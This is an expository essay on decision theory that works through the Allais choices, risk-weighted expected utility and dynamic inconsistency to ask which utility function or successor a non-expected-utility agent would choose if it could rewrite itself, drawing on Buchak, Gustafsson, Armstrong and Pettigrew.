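# Which utility function a non-expected-utility agent would adopt if it rewrote itself

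## Allais preferences and the wish to bind one's later choices

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choice will lead to. The standard theory ranks risky options by expected utility, which is calculated by giving each possible outcome a number for how good it is, weighting that number by the outcome's probability, and adding up the results. The agent should take the option with the highest total. Many people, even after reflection, rank some options in a way that no assignment of numbers to outcomes can reproduce. The best-known example is a set of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Theorists have since developed rival rules under which those choices make sense.

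An agent that follows a rule other than expected utility maximization can foresee, when it faces a sequence of choices, that it will later choose against the plan it now thinks best. This would give it a reason to edit its own decision rule if it could, which raises the question of what kind of agent it would become.

### Gambles, utility and independence

A gamble is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A utility function u gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes better. If a gamble yields outcomes o₁, …, oₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, its expected utility is

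EU = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + … + pₙ·u(oₙ).

An expected-utility agent, or EU agent, always prefers the gamble with the higher EU.

Utilities come from preferences between gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then on a scale where Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary because multiplying all the utilities by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, doesn't change any ranking.

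Ordinary caution about money fits this scheme. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who prefers £100 for sure to a 20% chance of £1,000. If £0, £100 and £1,000 have utilities of 0, 1 and 4 for her, the lottery has an expected utility of 0.8, less than the utility of 1 for the sure £100. Each extra pound matters less to her the more she already has, which is enough to explain her choice.

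In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed exactly which preferences an EU calculation can represent. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles, its preferences must not be circular, and they must respond smoothly to small changes in probability. The remaining condition is independence. If the agent prefers X to Y, it must also prefer a lottery between X and Z to a lottery between Y and Z, as long as Z has the same probability in both. A simple example makes independence hard to reject. Suppose a coin toss will send you to one of two countries, and someone adds spending money to the trip you take on heads. The gamble as a whole has improved, whatever you think of the trip on tails.

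### The Allais choices

Allais asked people to choose between A and B, and then between C and D. The prizes are in millions, and the columns give the chance of each.

| Gamble | 1% | 10% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Option A gives one million for sure, while B gives a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Option C gives an 11% chance of one million, and D gives a 10% chance of five million. People commonly choose A over B and D over C.

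Allais put such questions to participants at a Paris conference in 1952, including the founders of the theory he was attacking. According to a 1991 account by Munier, quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Allais Paradox Revisited* (2022), most of them chose A and D. So did Leonard Savage, even though this pair of choices violates his own axioms. It is less clear how common the pattern is among other people, so it is safer to say that many people choose this way than that most do. The philosopher Lara Buchak's *Replies to Commentators* (2017) reviews some of the evidence: about 40% of the subjects in an early study by MacCrimmon made the Allais choices, as did 14 of 38 in a later study by Oliver that used health outcomes instead of money.

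No utility function yields both choices. Write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of nothing, one million and five million. An EU agent takes A over B only if

u₁ > 0.10·u₅ + 0.89·u₁ + 0.01·u₀, that is, 0.11·u₁ > 0.10·u₅ + 0.01·u₀.

It takes D over C only if

0.10·u₅ + 0.90·u₀ > 0.11·u₁ + 0.89·u₀, that is, 0.10·u₅ + 0.01·u₀ > 0.11·u₁.

The two conditions contradict each other, whatever the three numbers are. The table shows how the contradiction follows from independence. A and B have the same payoff as each other in the 89% column, and so do C and D. Without that column, A is identical to C, and B to D. An agent that obeys independence ignores the column, so it must prefer A to B exactly when it prefers C to D.

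One response is to deny that the outcomes are the same. Winning nothing after turning down a sure million may bring a frustration that winning nothing in D does not. If that feeling is part of the outcome, the table's entries are wrong and there is no violation. This is surely right about some people, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that the same move would rescue any preferences. The interesting case is an agent that still picks A and D when the outcomes already include everything it cares about.

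### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's own theory, risk-weighted expected utility or REU, describes such an agent. It has a utility function u like anyone else's, and also a risk function r, which turns probabilities into weights. List the outcomes of a gamble from worst, o₁, to best, oₙ. Then

REU = u(o₁) + r(P₂)·[u(o₂) − u(o₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)·[u(oₙ) − u(oₙ₋₁)],

where Pᵢ is the probability of getting oᵢ or something better. The agent starts from the worst outcome, which it is certain to reach or exceed, and then adds each step up the ladder, weighted by r of the chance of climbing at least that far. With r(p) = p the formula reduces to expected utility. A convex r, such as r(p) = p², gives every chance short of certainty less than its full weight, and the agent is risk-averse. Two agents can therefore agree on all the probabilities and utilities and still disagree about what a gamble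 is worth, as *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) points out.

Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, notes that REU has the same form as the "anticipated utility" that John Quiggin introduced in 1982 to describe how people behave, and that Buchak's innovation was to offer it as an account of how they may rationally choose. He also specifies that r is continuous and strictly increasing, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. Because r is strictly increasing, improving any possible outcome of a gamble raises its value, so an REU agent never turns down a straightforward improvement when it compares two gambles.

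Take r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, one million and five million. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, work through this example, which is Buchak's:

- A: 1
- B: r(0.99)·1 + r(0.10)·1 = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901
- C: r(0.11)·1 = 0.0121
- D: r(0.10)·2 = 0.02

So the agent prefers A to B and D to C. An EU agent with the same utilities would value the four gambles at 1, 1.09, 0.11 and 0.20, and would take B and D. The agents differ because the value the REU agent places on an extra percentage point depends on the starting probability. Raising the chance of at least a million from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199 to the REU agent's valuation, but raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.0021.

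The example works for a range of utilities. Suppose winning nothing still has utility 0 and one million still has utility 1, while five million has utility k. With r(p) = p², the agent prefers A to B when k is below 2.99 and D to C when k is above 1.21, so any k between 1.21 and 2.99 gives the Allais pattern. With r(p) = p, k would have to be both below and above 1.1, which is the earlier contradiction in another form.

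REU faces a problem as a theory of real people, because a million is not a final outcome for someone whose life can still go well or badly after winning it. When Thoma and Weisberg replace each sum with a bell curve of possible lives (standard deviation 0.2 on the utility scale above), the agent values A at about 0.887 and B at about 0.900, and the Allais pattern disappears. They also regard p² as a rather extreme risk function, because an agent with that function and utility linear in money would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299. Buchak answers that more realistic, lopsided curves bring the pattern back, and that people who consider the puzzle treat the sums as final anyway. The dispute matters for explaining human choices, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic for an agent whose outcomes really are final, which is the agent considered from here on.

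### The reversal

The choice between A and B can be spread over time. A random draw comes first. With probability 0.89, the agent receives one million and has no choice to make. With probability 0.11, it chooses between one million for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of five million and a 1/11 chance of nothing.

Before the draw, the agent can compare two plans, each of which fixes what it will choose at every point it may reach. The plan to take the million amounts to A, which gives one million in every case. The plan to gamble amounts to B, which gives five million with probability 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10, one million with probability 0.89, and nothing with probability 0.01. The agent values A at 1 and B at 0.9901, so it plans to take the million.

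If the agent then reaches the choice, the million is still worth 1. The gamble is now worth r(10/11)·2 = (100/121)·2, or about 1.65, so the agent gambles.

The 89% chance of a million has dropped out of the agent's calculation, which removes the near-certainty that made a 1% risk of nothing look so bad. The agent has the same utilities and risk function as before, and nothing has happened that it did not expect.

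The corresponding tree for C and D differs only in the 89% branch, which now ends in nothing. Before the draw, the plan to take the million is worth 0.0121 and the plan to gamble is worth 0.02, so the agent plans to gamble. When it reaches the choice, the options and their values, 1 and 1.65, are the same as in the other tree, so it makes the same choice and gambles, as planned. But its plan depended on how the 89% branch ends, and that branch is no longer possible when the agent chooses.

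Buchak points out that under REU, a gamble inside a larger gamble has no fixed value, because what it contributes depends on the rest. In an example from Thoma and Weisberg, an agent with r(p) = p² faces equal chances of utilities 0, 1 and 2, and the REU is 5/9. If the two lower outcomes are treated as a separate gamble and replaced by its REU of 1/4, the total falls to 4/9. An EU agent can make such substitutions without changing the total, which is why, as Sarin and Wakker (1998) observe, it ends up doing what it planned.

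### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

The literature distinguishes three ways an agent can respond to a reversal of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces them with the example of Ulysses, who wants to hear the sirens and sail home but will want to stay on their island once he hears them.

A naive agent picks the plan it likes best without asking whether it will carry it out. A naive Ulysses leaves himself untied and never gets home. A sophisticated agent works backwards: it predicts what it will choose at the last point, treats that choice as fixed, and chooses the best of the remaining options. Ulysses is sophisticated when he has himself tied to the mast. A resolute agent picks the plan it likes best and follows it, even when it would otherwise prefer to deviate.

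Ulysses is an imperfect model for the REU agent, because the song changes what he wants. The REU agent has the same utility function u and risk function r when it chooses as when it made the plan, which makes resolute choice less strange in its case.

In the basic decision tree for A and B, a naive and a sophisticated agent both end up gambling, but only the sophisticated agent predicts this. They behave differently when they can act beforehand. Suppose that before the draw someone offers to lock in the million at the later choice for a fee worth 0.005 units of utility.

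| Agent | What it does | What it gets | Value before the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Declines the offer, expecting to take the million; gambles when the time comes | B | 0.9901 |
| Sophisticated | Predicts that it would gamble; pays the fee | A, less the fee | 0.995 |
| Resolute | Declines the offer; takes the million when the time comes | A | 1 |

People seem to do all three. In Hey's experiment, subjects made two successive decisions about how to allocate a sum of money, with a random event in between. Most behaved resolutely, a significant minority were sophisticated, and relatively few were naive or myopic. A myopic agent treats each choice as the only one it will face.

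In the 1970s and 1980s Peter Hammond argued that if an agent chooses at each point by what is still possible, it can always plan to follow the path it ranks best at the start only if it maximizes expected utility. *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* sorts the replies by the assumption each one gives up. Karni and Safra accept sophisticated choice and drop the requirement that plans and later choices agree. Grant, Kajii and Polak drop the assumption that a lottery over lotteries is equivalent to the single lottery one gets by multiplying out the probabilities. The most common reply, due to Mark Machina and Edward McClennen, is resolute choice, which lets branches that can no longer happen affect later choices.

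### What the reversal costs

*The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) gives the most exact account of what goes wrong. Its argument starts from two principles. The first is that an agent does not follow a plan if it prefers the prospect of another plan available at that point. The second is that rational preferences never force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality.

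The tree for A and B already violates the first principle. The agent has two plans. If it follows the plan to take the million, it passes up the gamble at the choice, even though it prefers the gamble at that point. If it follows the plan to gamble, it is heading for B before the draw, even though it prefers A at that point and could still plan for it. Either way it acts against its own preference, so by the second principle its preferences are irrational.

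Gustafsson points out that an agent who chooses A and D is in this position only if it also prefers one of the two options at the later choice, so an agent indifferent between the million and the gamble would escape. The REU agent, at 1.65 against 1, is far from indifferent.

Gustafsson has another argument that applies to anyone with the Allais preferences, indifferent or not. The agent chooses between A and B if a fair coin lands heads, and between C and D if it lands tails, but A and D now carry a small charge. If the charge is small enough, the agent still takes A on heads and D on tails. Before the toss, this gives it a 5% chance of five million, a 50% chance of one million and a 45% chance of nothing, less the charge. Taking B on heads and C on tails would give it the same chances without the charge, so it gains nothing by paying. With the utilities above, it would accept any charge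 up to 0.0079 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Foresight does not help, because no further choice follows. This version also assumes that a strict preference survives some small worsening of the preferred option, and that an agent prefers one gamble to another if it offers better outcomes at matching probabilities. Neither assumption should trouble a defender of REU, who already accepts a stronger dominance principle.

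The offer to lock in the million resembles a money pump (a series of trades that leaves an agent poorer for no gain) that Gustafsson describes in a note. The sophisticated agent pays up to 0.0099, the gap between A and B, for what it could have had for free by taking the million when asked. If the same draw settles the result whether or not it pays, paying leaves it worse off in every case than declining the offer and keeping to its plan.

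Someone who favours resolute choice will reject Gustafsson's first principle as it applies at the later choice, so the argument may not show that the agent's preferences are irrational. The agent has a reason to rewrite itself either way. Before the draw it prefers A to B, and it knows that if it keeps its current rule, it will get B or pay to avoid it. Since the only obstacle is its own later choice, it can get A and keep the fee by changing itself so that it will choose the million. It might do this by giving itself the resolve to stick to its plan, or by becoming an EU agent whose utility function ranks the million higher at that point. By its current standards, either change is worth 0.0099 in this tree. In the tree for C and D, resolve gains the agent nothing, because it already does what it planned. The new EU agent would take the million there too, since the options at the choice are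 the same. That would give the original agent C when it wanted D, a loss of 0.0079.

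## How an agent ranks its possible successors

The REU agent does better by becoming an EU agent in the tree for A and B, but worse in the tree for C and D. An agent deciding whether to rewrite itself usually doesn't know which choices lie ahead, so it has to weigh a successor's performance in some problems against its performance in others. It can do this with its own decision rule, which it already uses to weigh good possibilities against bad ones.

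### Armstrong's question

Stuart Armstrong's *Closest stable alternative preferences* (2015) starts from the claim, which he calls almost a theorem, that an expected-utility agent is stable, meaning it has no reason to change its decision rule or build successors that follow a different one. Everitt and colleagues proved a version of this in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). In their model, an agent does not modify itself if it considers the effects of self-modification and judges the future by its current utility function.

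Armstrong thinks the claim is somewhat stronger in the opposite direction. An agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is under pressure to turn itself into one that does, or at least into something that behaves like one. He suggests that instead of dismissing such agents as unstable, people who study them should ask, "what kind of stable design would that agent converge to?" They could then check whether the stable design keeps whatever made the original attractive.

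The pressure to self-modify comes from money pumps. Armstrong assumes that the agent can compare any two gambles and that its preferences respond smoothly to changes in probability (the continuity axiom). If such an agent has circular preferences or violates independence, it is vulnerable to money pumps. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) examines a similar argument, that advanced AI systems will act like EU agents because they will avoid guaranteed losses. He finds a gap in the argument, since nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss to every agent that violates continuity. This gap does not protect an REU agent, which satisfies continuity and violates only independence.

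More importantly, the money pump argument shows at best that the agent will end up acting as if it had some utility function, without showing which one. A successor that cared only about collecting stamps could be just as safe from money pumps as one that cared about what the original agent wants. To find out which successor the agent would choose, we need to know how it ranks them.

Armstrong describes two ways an agent with unlimited memory and computing power might respond to the pressure. It could keep its old preferences and a record of its past decisions, and depart from those preferences whenever following them would complete a pattern that loses it something. Or it could make what he calls an "ultra choice", in which it surveys every possible decision algorithm (a complete rule for turning inputs into actions) and picks the one whose expected consequences it likes best. It then has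 nothing left to decide, so it can't come into conflict with its own later choices.

Real agents can't survey every algorithm or remember everything they have done. Armstrong expects limits on storage, computing power and foresight to lead to different stable preferences. He also expects the pressure to depend on how much the agent has to decide, ranging from none for an agent that makes one decision to a lot for one that makes trillions of related decisions. His post is a call for research and gives no method for calculating which preferences an agent would end up with. It does report an early finding that an agent that comes close to maximizing the expectation of u might turn into a true EU agent, but "it might not be u that it maximises".

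A stable agent may not have to be an EU agent. A later forum post, *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?*, suggests economies as a possible exception. People who care a lot about some event may spend their money preparing for it, which leaves them with less influence if it never happens. Adding a chance of the event can therefore change what the economy pursues if the event doesn't happen, which violates independence. Yet economies tend to become more capable over time. The example is tentative, because nobody has a theory of how an economy would protect itself from thieves or invaders, but it is a reason not to restrict the list of successors to EU agents from the start.

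### From successors to distributions over outcomes

An agent can make the ultra choice by calculation once it has probabilities for the decision problems it may face. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew set out the calculation in a 2022 blog post, *Self-recommending decision theories*. He represents each possible situation as a pair (d, w), where d is the decision problem the agent faces and w is the state of the world, which determines the outcome of each option. The agent assigns a probability to every pair and can then score a successor in three steps.

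1. For each pair, work out which option the successor would choose in d and what outcome that option has in w. The complete list of the successor's choices is its plan.
2. For each outcome, add up the probabilities of all the pairs that lead to it. This gives F, the plan's probability distribution over final outcomes.
3. Apply the present agent's decision rule to F, as if F were a single gamble. This gives V(F), the value that the present agent assigns to the successor.

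For an REU agent, V(F) is the REU of F. In the formula for REU, o₁, …, oₙ are now all the outcomes the plan could produce in any of the problems, ordered from worst to best, and Pᵢ is the overall probability of getting oᵢ or something better. Both u and r are the present agent's functions, whatever the successor uses to choose. F* is the distribution of the plan with the highest value.

The same calculation applies whether the successor is the same agent, an edited version of it or someone else choosing on its behalf. *Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek 2025) describes an investor who must leave instructions for a stockbroker, or appoint a proxy, before she knows what will be on offer. Suppose there is an 11% chance that the proxy will have to choose between a safe stock and a risky one, and an 89% chance that the investor will receive £1 million with no choice to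 make. With the right payoffs, this is the tree for A and B, and an investor who would buy the risky stock herself may want a proxy who would buy the safe one.

The agent ranks successors by V(F), applying its rule once to F as a whole. This assumes that it treats a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to the single lottery with the same overall probabilities. An agent that distinguishes between the two, as Grant, Kajii and Polak allow, could instead find the REU of the successor's choice in each problem and then combine those numbers. The unmodified agent would always rank highest, because it makes the choice with the highest REU in every problem, so such an agent has no reason of this kind to rewrite itself. Combining separate REUs doesn't suit an agent that treats the two lotteries as equivalent, because it gives each problem a fixed value, and under REU a gamble has no fixed value when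 it is part of a larger gamble.

An agent that ranks successors by V(F) may decide to remain open to exploitation. Pettigrew (2025), in *Lecture 4*, gives an example with the steep risk function r(p) = p³ and a tennis match that each player is equally likely to win. In one series of offers, a bookmaker offers the agent a bet on one player and then a bet against her. Each bet gains 2 if it wins and loses 1 otherwise. Taken alone, each has an REU of −1 + 0.125·3 = −0.625, so the agent declines both, although accepting both would guarantee a gain of 1. In an equally likely second series, both bets are on the same player, so accepting them could mean losing 2.

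The first bet is the same in both series, so no plan can accept it in one and decline it in the other. Pettigrew reports that the agent ranks declining everything highest. If we work through the eight possible plans, the second best is to accept the first bet and then accept the second only if it is against the player. That plan is worth about −0.14, compared with 0 for declining everything. The agent can therefore see that it is exploitable in one series and still see no reason to change.

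### What the comparison takes for granted

The agent must have foreseen every problem it might face and given each a probability. This is a strong assumption for people, because there are few decision problems that anyone can be certain of never facing, as Pettigrew and colleagues point out. A problem missing from the list doesn't contribute to F, so two successors with the same score could handle it very differently.

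The agent and its successor must also have the same beliefs. When the successor learns which problem it faces, it updates the agent's original probabilities in the standard way, by discarding the cases it now knows to be false. Without this assumption, an REU agent could carry out its best plan while keeping its utilities and its risk function. In the tree for A and B, it would take the million if, on reaching the choice, it lowered its probability of winning the gamble from 10/11 to below about 0.707, because the gamble's REU would then be less than 1. But reaching the choice is no evidence that the gamble is less likely to pay off. Pettigrew and colleagues mention such changes in belief as a possible defence of REU and call them "a significant bullet to bite".

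The model also assumes that only outcomes matter, so an outcome has the same utility whichever successor brings it about. The model would need changes to cover someone who would feel terrible about losing after turning down a sure million and who could edit that feeling away, because the edit would alter the outcomes as well as the choices. Armstrong also sets aside cases in which other agents care about the agent's internal structure or put it under social pressure to change. Finally, the model assumes that the rewrite cannot affect which problems arise. This excludes Newcomb's problem, in which someone predicts what the agent will choose and puts more money in a box if the prediction is favourable. Even an agent that thinks its decision rule is correct may have reason to change it before the prediction, but an REU agent has a different motive for self-modification.

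The final assumption is that rewriting uses no resources and works as intended. Everitt and colleagues likewise assume that their agent knows how its actions will modify it, and a commenter on Armstrong's post objected that a real agent might not be able to tell whether a modification would succeed. This assumption is easier to relax than the others. The agent can subtract the resources a rewrite uses from each outcome and include the chance of a failed rewrite when it calculates F. A smaller matter to settle in advance is what a successor does when it is indifferent between two options. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, includes how ties will break in the description of each possible situation, so that every successor has a definite plan.

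### Four candidates

The agent can choose not to modify itself. It then applies its old rule to each problem as it arises, using the same u and r and the probabilities it has at that time.

The agent could also choose an EU successor that keeps its utility function u and drops its risk function. This looks like the most conservative repair, because it leaves the utility of every outcome unchanged and removes the attitude to risk that causes the reversals. If u captures everything the agent cares about, we would naturally expect the agent to prefer this successor to any other EU agent.

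The present agent ranks successors by the distributions over outcomes they produce. It would therefore accept an EU successor whose utilities differ from its own, as long as those utilities lead to the right choices.

The remaining candidate is a resolute copy, which keeps both u and r and sticks to the plan with the highest V(F). No successor can outrank it, because no plan has a higher value than the one it follows. The copy has to either remember the plan or work it out again, and working it out again requires keeping track of problems that could have arisen but didn't. An EU successor needs no such memory, because it can calculate what to do from the options in front of it.

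Other possible successors include REU agents that share a utility function but have different risk functions. Pettigrew mostly compares these, and the next example includes one.

### Pettigrew's two problems

In the simplest example from *Self-recommending decision theories*, the agent knows that it will face one of two problems, each with probability 1/2. The world is in one of two equally likely states, and the state is independent of which problem the agent faces. The payoffs are in units of u, and r(p) = p².

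| Problem | Option | State 1 | State 2 | REU of the option alone | EU of the option alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | a | 3 | 6 | 3.75 | 4.5 |
| First | b | 2 | 8 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Second | a′ | 4 | 19 | 7.75 | 11.5 |
| Second | b′ | 7 | 9 | 7.5 | 8 |

Each REU is the lower payoff plus a quarter of the difference between the two payoffs, because r(1/2) = 1/4. The REU of a, for example, is 3 + 3/4. The unmodified agent therefore picks a in the first problem and a′ in the second. An EU successor with u picks b in the first and a′ in the second.

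Before it knows which problem it will face, the agent sees each plan as a gamble with four equally likely outcomes. The probability of reaching at least the second-worst outcome is 3/4, the probability of reaching at least the third-worst is 1/2, and the probability of getting the best is 1/4. Squaring these gives weights of 9/16, 4/16 and 1/16 for the three steps up from the worst outcome. The plan (a, a′) can yield 3, 4, 6 or 19, so its value is

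V = 3 + (9/16)·1 + (4/16)·2 + (1/16)·13 = 4.875.

The plan (b, b′) can yield 2, 7, 8 or 9, so its value is

V = 2 + (9/16)·5 + (4/16)·1 + (1/16)·1 = 5.125.

Pettigrew gives these two values, which are enough to show that the agent prefers (b, b′) to the plan it would follow if it stayed as it is. He doesn't calculate the values of the other two plans or work out which successors would follow each one, but the same formula gives the rest of the table.

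| Plan | Possible outcomes | V | Successors that carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| (b, b′) | 2, 7, 8, 9 | 5.125 | Resolute copy; EU successor with utility min(x, 9) |
| (a, b′) | 3, 6, 7, 9 | 5.0625 | REU successor with u and r(p) = p³ |
| (a, a′) | 3, 4, 6, 19 | 4.875 | Unmodified agent |
| (b, a′) | 2, 4, 8, 19 | 4.8125 | EU successor with u |

The EU successor that keeps the agent's own utility function, u, comes last. The agent would rather stay as it is than become this successor, but it would be willing to become a different EU agent. One acceptable successor assigns a payoff of x the utility min(x, 9), so it treats every payoff above 9 as equal to 9, the most that the best plan ever yields. For this successor, a and b are still worth 4.5 and 5, but a′ falls to (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5 while b′ stays at 8, so it picks b and b′.

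A fee that lowers every outcome by the same amount lowers V by that amount, so the agent would pay up to 0.25 to become a resolute copy or an EU agent with utility min(x, 9), and up to 0.0625 to avoid becoming an EU agent with u.

Most of the change comes from the payoff of 19. When the agent considers the second problem alone, 19 is the better of two equally likely outcomes and gets a weight of 1/4, which is just enough for a′ to beat b′. When the agent considers both problems together, 19 is the best of four outcomes and gets a weight of 1/16. An EU agent with u weights outcomes by their probability, so it gives 19 a weight of 1/4 in a plan and keeps choosing a′.

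Which option the agent wants its successor to pick in the first problem also depends on what the successor would pick in the second, even though the successor will face only one of them. If the successor would pick a′ in the second problem, the agent wants it to pick a in the first, since (a, a′) is better than (b, a′) by 1/16. If it would pick b′, the agent wants it to pick b, again by a margin of 1/16. The agent therefore has to compare complete plans and can't improve a successor one problem at a time.

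Changing the risk function alone can't produce the best plan, (b, b′). An REU successor that keeps u picks b over a only if r(1/2) is greater than 1/3, and picks b′ over a′ only if r(1/2) is less than 3/13, or about 0.23. No risk function meets both conditions. A more risk-averse successor, such as one with r(p) = p³, would choose (a, b′), which the agent prefers to staying as it is. The agent has to change the utilities to get a successor that chooses (b, b′) by applying an ordinary decision rule to each problem.

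The resolute copy and the EU agent with utility min(x, 9) get the same score because both carry out the same plan. They would behave differently if something unforeseen happened. The EU agent would be indifferent between a certain payoff of 9 and a certain payoff of 19, which does no harm unless it faces that choice.

Pettigrew concedes that it would be unfair to condemn REU over a single pair of problems, since the theory might make up for it on others. He then tests it on much wider ranges of problems. But for an agent that expects to face this pair, the example is enough to determine what the agent should become.

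### An even chance of either Allais pair

The agent doesn't always prefer staying as it is to maximizing the expectation of u. Suppose it is equally likely to face a choice between A and B or a choice between C and D. With the same utilities as before (0 for nothing, 1 for one million and 2 for five million) and the same risk function, r(p) = p², the value of a plan is the square of its chance of yielding at least one million, plus the square of its chance of yielding five million.

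| Plan | Chance of at least one million | Chance of five million | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, C) | 0.555 | 0 | 0.308025 |
| (B, D) | 0.545 | 0.10 | 0.307025 |
| (A, D) | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.305 |
| (B, C) | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.305 |

The unmodified agent follows the Allais pattern, choosing A from one pair and D from the other. This plan ties for last place with (B, C), which reverses both of the agent's preferences but has the same distribution over prizes. An EU successor with u follows (B, D) and does better. The resolute copy follows (A, C) and does best. An EU successor whose utilities for the three prizes are 0, 1 and 1.05 follows the same plan, because it values A at 1 and B at 0.995, and C at 0.11 and D at 0.105.

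The agent no longer prefers A because choosing it no longer guarantees a million. If the agent has an even chance of facing A and B, and would choose D from the other pair, choosing A raises its overall chance of at least a million from 54.5% to 55%. That adds about 0.0055 to V, compared with 0.0199 when the agent is sure to face A and B. Choosing A also halves the chance of five million from 10% to 5%, which lowers V by 0.0075.

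The even odds aren't essential. Let q be the probability that the agent will face A and B. The plan (A, D) has a higher value than (A, C) only if q is below about 0.283, and a higher value than (B, D) only if q is above about 0.645. Since q can't be both, the Allais pattern is never the best plan unless the agent is certain which pair it will face. The difference between the two plans that can come first is

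V(B, D) − V(A, C) = 0.01·(0.79 − 1.78q),

so (B, D) is best when q is below about 0.444, and (A, C) is best when q is above it. In the lower range, the agent can do no better than to become an EU agent with its own utility function.

If q is 0.8, the agent ranks the successors in the same order as in Pettigrew's example. An EU agent with utilities of 0, 1 and 1.05 scores about 0.676, the unmodified agent 0.673, and an EU agent with u 0.669. The agent's utilities and risk function are the same as at even odds, where it preferred becoming an EU agent with u to staying as it is.

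## When the agent would rather stay as it is

An agent that ranks its own future choices at least as high as any alternative has no reason to rewrite itself. This was true of the REU agent in the tree for C and D, but not in the tree for A and B or in Pettigrew's pair of problems. Whether an REU agent wants to change depends on the decisions it expects to face, while an EU agent never wants to change, whatever it expects.

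Pettigrew calls a decision theory self-recommending if, when an agent uses it to decide which theory to use for future choices, that same theory is one of the permissible options. Otherwise the theory is self-undermining.

### Why expected utility recommends itself

An EU agent values a plan at its expected utility, which is a sum over the problems it might face:

EU of the plan = P(d₁)·EU(choice in d₁) + P(d₂)·EU(choice in d₂) + …,

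where P(d) is the probability of facing problem d. Nothing the agent would do in d₁ alters the term for d₂. The best plan is therefore the one that makes each term as large as possible, and an EU agent does this anyway when it picks the best option in whichever problem arises.

Pettigrew and colleagues prove this for any probabilities over decision problems, assuming that utilities have upper and lower limits and that the agent's way of choosing doesn't affect the state of the world. The result holds even if the problem is evidence about the state, as when a bookmaker who offers good odds may know something, provided the agent updates its probabilities in the standard way. They also prove a converse: any successor with some chance of choosing an option that doesn't maximize expected utility has a strictly lower value. An EU agent might replace its internal workings with faster ones, but it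 would reject any change that could lead it to choose a worse option.

For an REU agent, the probability of getting at least a certain outcome is also a sum over problems. But the agent applies r to the total, and unless r(p) = p, r of a sum generally differs from the sum of the r's. So the amount a choice in one problem adds to V depends on the choices in all the others. This is why the payoff of 19 had a weight of 1/4 within its own problem and only 1/16 within the plan. Picking the best option in each problem may still produce the best plan, but it is no longer guaranteed to.

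### From the Allais choices to any violation of independence

*Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew and colleagues, *Theory and Decision*, October 2025) begins with the Allais choices. An agent that prefers A to B and D to C, and isn't indifferent at the later choice, must want a different successor in one of the two trees. If it would gamble at that later choice, as the REU agent does, it wants to change in the tree for A and B. If it would take the million, it wants to change in the tree for C and D, where the best plan is to gamble.

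An agent that is indifferent at the choice needs separate treatment, because its rule allows either option and one of them always belongs to the best plan. Pettigrew and colleagues add £1 to both payoffs of the gamble, so that the agent strictly prefers to gamble. But if it originally preferred A to B by any appreciable margin, the extra pound doesn't reverse that preference, so before the draw it still wants a successor that takes the million.

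The construction works for any violation of independence. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, but prefers a lottery with a 30% chance of Y and a 70% chance of Z to one with a 30% chance of X and a 70% chance of Z. If it expects a 30% chance of having to choose between X and Y, and will otherwise receive Z, it wants a successor that picks Y, even though it would pick X if left unchanged. An agent that never wants its successor to choose differently, whatever it expects to face, and that meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's other conditions is an EU agent by their theorem.

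For every decision rule that violates independence, this result gives one set of probabilities under which the agent wants to change. An agent that assigns different probabilities may be content to stay as it is.

### Wider ranges of problems

A defender of REU could object that the probabilities of 11% and 89% were chosen to cause trouble. Pettigrew and colleagues therefore consider an agent that expects to choose between two options but doesn't yet know their payoffs, which depend on which of two states obtains. They draw the four payoffs independently from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and can be flat, sloped or humped. They vary the distribution (25 versions), the probability of the first state (0.1 to 0.9) and the exponent k in the risk function r(p) = pᵏ (0.5 to 2 in steps of 0.1, leaving out 1).

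In all 3,375 combinations tested, the agent prefers some successor to staying as it is. At least one such successor has the same utilities and probabilities but a different exponent. These results come from computations for one family of risk functions and a simple class of problems, and the paper states that it does not have a general theorem.

A 2023 draft that Pettigrew wrote alone gives more detail about which exponents the agent would prefer. In that draft, the payoffs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the first state has a probability of 0.3.

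| Agent's exponent | Exponents it ranks above its own | Does it prefer EU with u to itself? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (risk-seeking) | 0.5 to 1.1 | Yes |
| 0.7 (risk-seeking) | 0.7 to 1.03 | Yes |
| 1.5 (risk-averse) | 1.05 to 1.5 | No |
| 2 (risk-averse) | 1.2 to 2 | No |

All four agents would like to be closer to neutral about risk. The risk-seeking agents would become expected-utility agents and keep their utility functions. The risk-averse agents would make themselves less risk-averse, but would rather stay as they are than become expected-utility agents with utility function u.

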